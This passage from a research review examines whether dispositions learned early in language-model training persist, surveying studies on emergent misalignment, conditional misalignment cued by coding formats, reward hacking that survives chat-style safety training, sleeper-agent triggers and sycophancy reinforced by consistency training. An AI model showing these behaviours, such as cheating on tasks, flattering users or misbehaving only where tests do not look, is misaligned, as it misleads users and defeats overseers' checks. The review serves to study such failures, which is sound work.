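Bhatia and colleagues cite a later post as evidence that the pattern extends to safety. In *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, Engels, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) took Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash after pretraining and gave them SFT but no reinforcement learning. They compared these models with the production versions, which had also gone through the later stages of training. The two groups scored much the same on ethical dilemmas, on refusing harmful and harmless requests, and on a programming task where they could cheat. They also behaved similarly on 50,000 real user prompts. The researchers had not expected this, and warn that it may not hold for other model families or later versions of Gemini.

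The comparison doesn't show how strongly the later stages pushed on these properties. For instance, if most of the reinforcement learning rewarded correct solutions to technical problems, it may hardly have opposed what SFT taught, just as ordinary preference data hardly opposed the stances on immigration.

*Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail?*, a follow-up post by the same team at Google DeepMind, reports that deleting the SFT examples that display an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly at preventing it. The traits the team examined include expressions of negative emotion and confusion about the date. A model evidently learns more from a dataset than the behaviour its examples plainly display, which makes it harder to design later training that opposes everything the model learned.

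### Emergent misalignment and its quick repair

The best-known case of such spread is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding requests answered with insecure code, the model also gave dangerous medical advice, lied about facts and praised Nazis.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that training on incorrect advice about health, law or car maintenance has the same effect. They looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into features, in this case 2.1 million of them. One feature was most active on passages where morally questionable characters speak abusively. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

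Their explanation is that a model learns many personas in pretraining, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a persona that would give such answers, along with that persona's other behaviours. On this view, later training selects among dispositions that earlier training supplied. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* offers some support, since the pretrained model's alignment scores on individual questions correlate weakly with those of the misaligned models (about 0.3 on the larger question sets).

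Wang and colleagues then tried to reverse the misalignment in a copy of GPT-4o that they had fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, about 2% as many examples as had caused the misalignment. The share of misaligned answers to 44 test questions fell to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Training for the same number of steps on correct health advice instead left the share at 0.5%.

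On a wider set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour declined, but some were still above their original level after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice kept writing insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that correct examples from another field mainly suppress the spread of the bad behaviour, while correct examples from the same field reverse more of the original training.

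### Models that pass the usual tests

The 44 questions were unlike the coding requests that had caused the misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested repaired models in a setting closer to the original training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 ordinary conversations with helpful and harmless answers. They asked eight open questions, such as how to make money quickly, first plainly and then with an instruction to write the answer in a programming format. They did three training runs per condition and collected 100 answers to each question from each run.

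After fine-tuning on 10,000 ordinary conversations, the models gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions. With the coding instruction, they gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment because the bad behaviour appears only when the prompt resembles the harmful training data. When it appears, it is as broad as before and covers topics unrelated to code.

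However, the rate is very low. The three models gave 800 answers each, so 0.41% is about ten misaligned answers out of 2,400, compared with about one without the coding instruction. In one model examined in detail, the misaligned answers came from only two of the eight questions. Experiments with GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and another set of ordinary conversations gave consistent results, so the effect is probably real. But before any repair, coding-related cues had raised the rate of misaligned answers in GPT-4o from 20% to 65%. The prompts differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but the ordinary conversations apparently removed nearly all of the conditional misbehaviour too.

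Dubiński and colleagues also mixed the insecure code with ordinary conversations from the start. They did three runs for most mixtures and six for a few. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

| Model and training | Plain questions | With coding instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insecure code and then 10,000 conversations | Near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4o, mixture with 20% insecure code | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
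| GPT-4o, mixture with 90% insecure code | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, mixture with 20% insecure code | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, mixture with 90% insecure code | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Mixing worked nearly as well as repair on the plain questions, but far worse with the coding instruction. The original dataset contained 6,000 examples of insecure code, so insecure code made up about 38% of the repaired GPT-4o's fine-tuning data overall. A mixture with that share would probably show a rate between 22% and 25%, more than 50 times the rate after repair.

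This comparison comes close to a test of order, because it uses the same two kinds of data in sequence and mixed together. It suggests that the data that came last mattered most. But the researchers didn't match the total amounts of data, and they didn't try training on the conversations first and the insecure code last. With that order, the model would probably misbehave on the plain questions too, as GPT-4o did when Betley and colleagues fine-tuned it on insecure code after its normal safety training.

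Conditional misbehaviour in the repaired models is not in itself a sign that an early goal has survived. The pattern was much stronger in models trained on mixtures, even though a mixture has no earlier stage whose goal could survive. A model can fit insecure code either by behaving badly in general or by behaving badly only when the context looks like code, and ordinary conversations in the mixture count against the first but not the second. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the plain questions, but when the questions mentioned fishing or the sea, up to 8.7% of its answers to three of them were misaligned.

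Hidden effects of this kind may still leave traces inside the model. When Wang and colleagues mixed bad examples into good ones, the feature linked to abusive characters became more active once 5% of the data was bad, although the model still passed every behavioural test. Misaligned answers appeared only when bad examples reached 25% of the data for health advice and 75% for code.

### Safety training after reward hacking

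Much more of the misbehaviour remained in a more realistic training pipeline. MacDiarmid and colleagues took models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and gave them safety training based on human feedback, with prompts that resembled ordinary chats. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the misalignment disappeared in tests that looked like chats, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model worked as an agent on longer tasks.

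The safety training changed the models' behavior mainly in settings that shared its format. This fits the idea that it taught the models how to behave in chats and gave them little reason to behave differently elsewhere. We can't tell from this whether the same amount of safety training on agent tasks would have worked, or whether safety training before the cheating would have left more or less misalignment.

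In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave only when a trigger appeared. The triggered behaviour could persist through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which researchers search for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train the model against it.

### When the model supplies its own corrections

Later training can also strengthen an earlier disposition by accident. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) studied methods that train a model to agree with itself. One method has the model generate several answers to each prompt, then fine-tunes it on the answer it is most confident in. Such methods are cheap because nobody has to supply correct answers, but this also means there is no independent standard to correct the model against.

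The researchers fine-tuned open models to create 108 flawed models, each showing one of four kinds of misbehaviour, and then applied seven consistency methods in 602 runs. With the methods that fine-tune a model on its own answers, reward hacking fell in 63% of runs and emergent misalignment fell in 72%. Sycophancy fell in only 25% of runs and usually rose. The fourth kind of misbehaviour, reliance on misleading patterns in the data, fell about as often as it rose.

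The sycophancy result is the most relevant to learned goals. Africa and Mani had trained these models only on arithmetic problems where the user proposed a correct answer and the model confirmed it. "Confirm correct answers" and "agree with the user" produce the same behaviour on these problems, much as "go to the coin" and "go right" did in CoinRun. When users proposed wrong answers in the test, the models often confirmed those too. One of the consistency methods trains a model to have the same internal activations whether or not the prompt contains a misleading cue. It increased sycophancy by 18.8 percentage points on average but reduced reward hacking by 55.2 points.

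In a control experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on a single answer they had generated for each prompt, without selecting or revising it. Reward hacking fell by 7.1 points on average, and sycophancy barely changed. Further training on a model's own output can therefore weaken some faults without any pressure towards consistency. The rise in sycophancy seems to come from selecting or revising the answers. Sycophantic answers all followed much the same pattern of validation and praise, whereas reward hacking took many forms, so a method that favours consistent answers has more to reinforce in the sycophantic model.

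The word "entrench" in the paper's title can therefore mislead. The later stage trained the models partly on sycophantic answers, so the sycophancy did not have to withstand training that opposed it. The result might have been very different if the trainers had supplied correct replies to users' mistakes. Africa and Mani also note that they created all the faults artificially and did not test deceptive models.

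Even so, the effect of the consistency methods depended heavily on the models' earlier training. The methods increased sycophancy by 19.8 points on average in the pretrained versions of Llama 3.1, but the average change was close to zero in the versions that had already gone through instruction tuning with human feedback. This difference is an example of history dependence, but it isn't evidence about the effect of training order.

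Wang and colleagues found a similar difference with harmful training. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice generated by another process, earlier safety training made little difference. When they used reinforcement learning to reward bad answers from a reasoning model, the version without safety training became substantially more misaligned. The researchers suggest that a model's initial behaviour matters more when it generates its own training data. The agent in the two-room example missed the larger reward for the same reason.

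### Good training first, bad training second

Developers want early training to last when later training is harmful. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They replaced 5% of one model's usual reinforcement-learning data with conversations in which it was rewarded for traits such as honesty, fairness and caution. A second model received the same amount of training on the usual data only. The first model did better on 44 of 53 other tests of safety and benefit.

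The researchers then fine-tuned models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers. The model with the beneficial training kept higher alignment scores than the comparison model, and its scores fell less. As with refusal erosion, the smaller fall is better evidence of resistance than the higher scores.

Jagadeesh and colleagues say that further work must isolate the source of this persistence. One possible source is earlier practice in the same field. Medicine was one of the twelve fields in the beneficial data, so the model had practised giving honest medical answers before the later training rewarded bad ones. The researchers had also trained a model on beneficial data that excluded health and science, to see whether the benefits would spread to health. Giving that model the same harmful fine-tuning would help to show whether resistance requires practice in the same field.

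### Suppressed or erased

When an earlier behaviour no longer appears, training may have removed its cause or only added something that counteracts it. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), researchers edited a model's weights to change its behaviour and then fine-tuned it. The behaviour could return substantially towards its original form, even though fine-tuning reversed only 0.4% of the edit on average and never more than 2%. Fine-tuning changed the weights more along the edited direction than along random directions, but mostly in ways that did not undo the edit.

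The experiment shows that a change in the weights can remain almost intact after its effect on behaviour has largely gone. The change in this case was an edit, though, not a goal that the model acquired through training. Whether the remaining change can influence the model again in other situations is a separate question.

Researchers can look for suppressed behaviour by continuing to train a model on harmless tasks and seeing whether the behaviour returns. Tice and colleagues did this with the models pretrained on text about well-behaved AI systems. The benefits of that pretraining persisted, even though other researchers had found that harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety training. This shows that an early disposition can last when later training doesn't oppose it, which is a much easier condition than the one the repaired models faced.

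### Two readings of persistence

Two explanations fit most of these results. Early training may have given the model a general disposition that persists through later training and shows wherever nothing suppresses it. If so, a repaired GPT-4o is still broadly malicious but has learned to hide this in ordinary conversations. Alternatively, the model may have learned to behave differently in different kinds of situation, and later training changed its behaviour only in the situations it covered. In that case, the repair taught GPT-4o to behave well in conversations but didn't teach it what to do in code-like contexts.

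The split between chats and agent tasks in MacDiarmid and colleagues' models supports the second reading, as do the mixtures of good and bad data, which produced conditional misbehaviour without any earlier stage. But coverage alone doesn't explain why a coding instruction brings out bad advice on unrelated subjects. The model must have learned something general enough to affect them all, even if only certain contexts activate it. Ordinary conversations also greatly reduced misbehaviour under the coding instruction, which suggests that behaviour in the two contexts has a common cause.

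The behavioural definition of a learned goal is consistent with both readings, but the readings lead to different predictions about further training.

An experiment to separate them could start with identical copies of one model and vary both the order of training and the format of the good examples. The insecure code would come before, after or mixed with a fixed set of good examples. One version of that set would include good answers in the programming format, and another would have the same number of good answers in plain form only. All the copies would then receive the same further training on neutral material. The tests would use plain questions, the programming format from the good examples, and several other code-like formats absent from both versions.

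If coverage is the whole explanation, enough further training that includes good answers in the programming format should remove the misbehaviour there in every copy, whichever stage came first. Misbehaviour in the other formats should fall only to the extent that they resemble the programming format. If an early disposition survives, the copies that started with insecure code should still misbehave more often in the other formats than the copies trained on the mixture, even after equally broad correction. Either result can be measured without guessing what the model "really" wants.

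The experiment would need many test answers. At a rate of 0.4%, 800 answers from one model would contain only about three misaligned ones, while 10,000 would contain about 40. The experiment would also need several training runs for each combination, because emergent misalignment varied so much between the two seeds in Schreiber and Goldstein's study.

A further test could look for dispositions that the first tests missed. The researchers would fine-tune each repaired model, and a copy that had never seen insecure code, on a small number of new insecure examples. If the repaired model became broadly misaligned after 50 examples and the untouched copy needed 500, some effect of the earlier training must have survived the repair. The researchers would have to measure misalignment on questions unrelated to coding, because a model that only relearned insecure coding faster might have kept the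 skill without any wider disposition.
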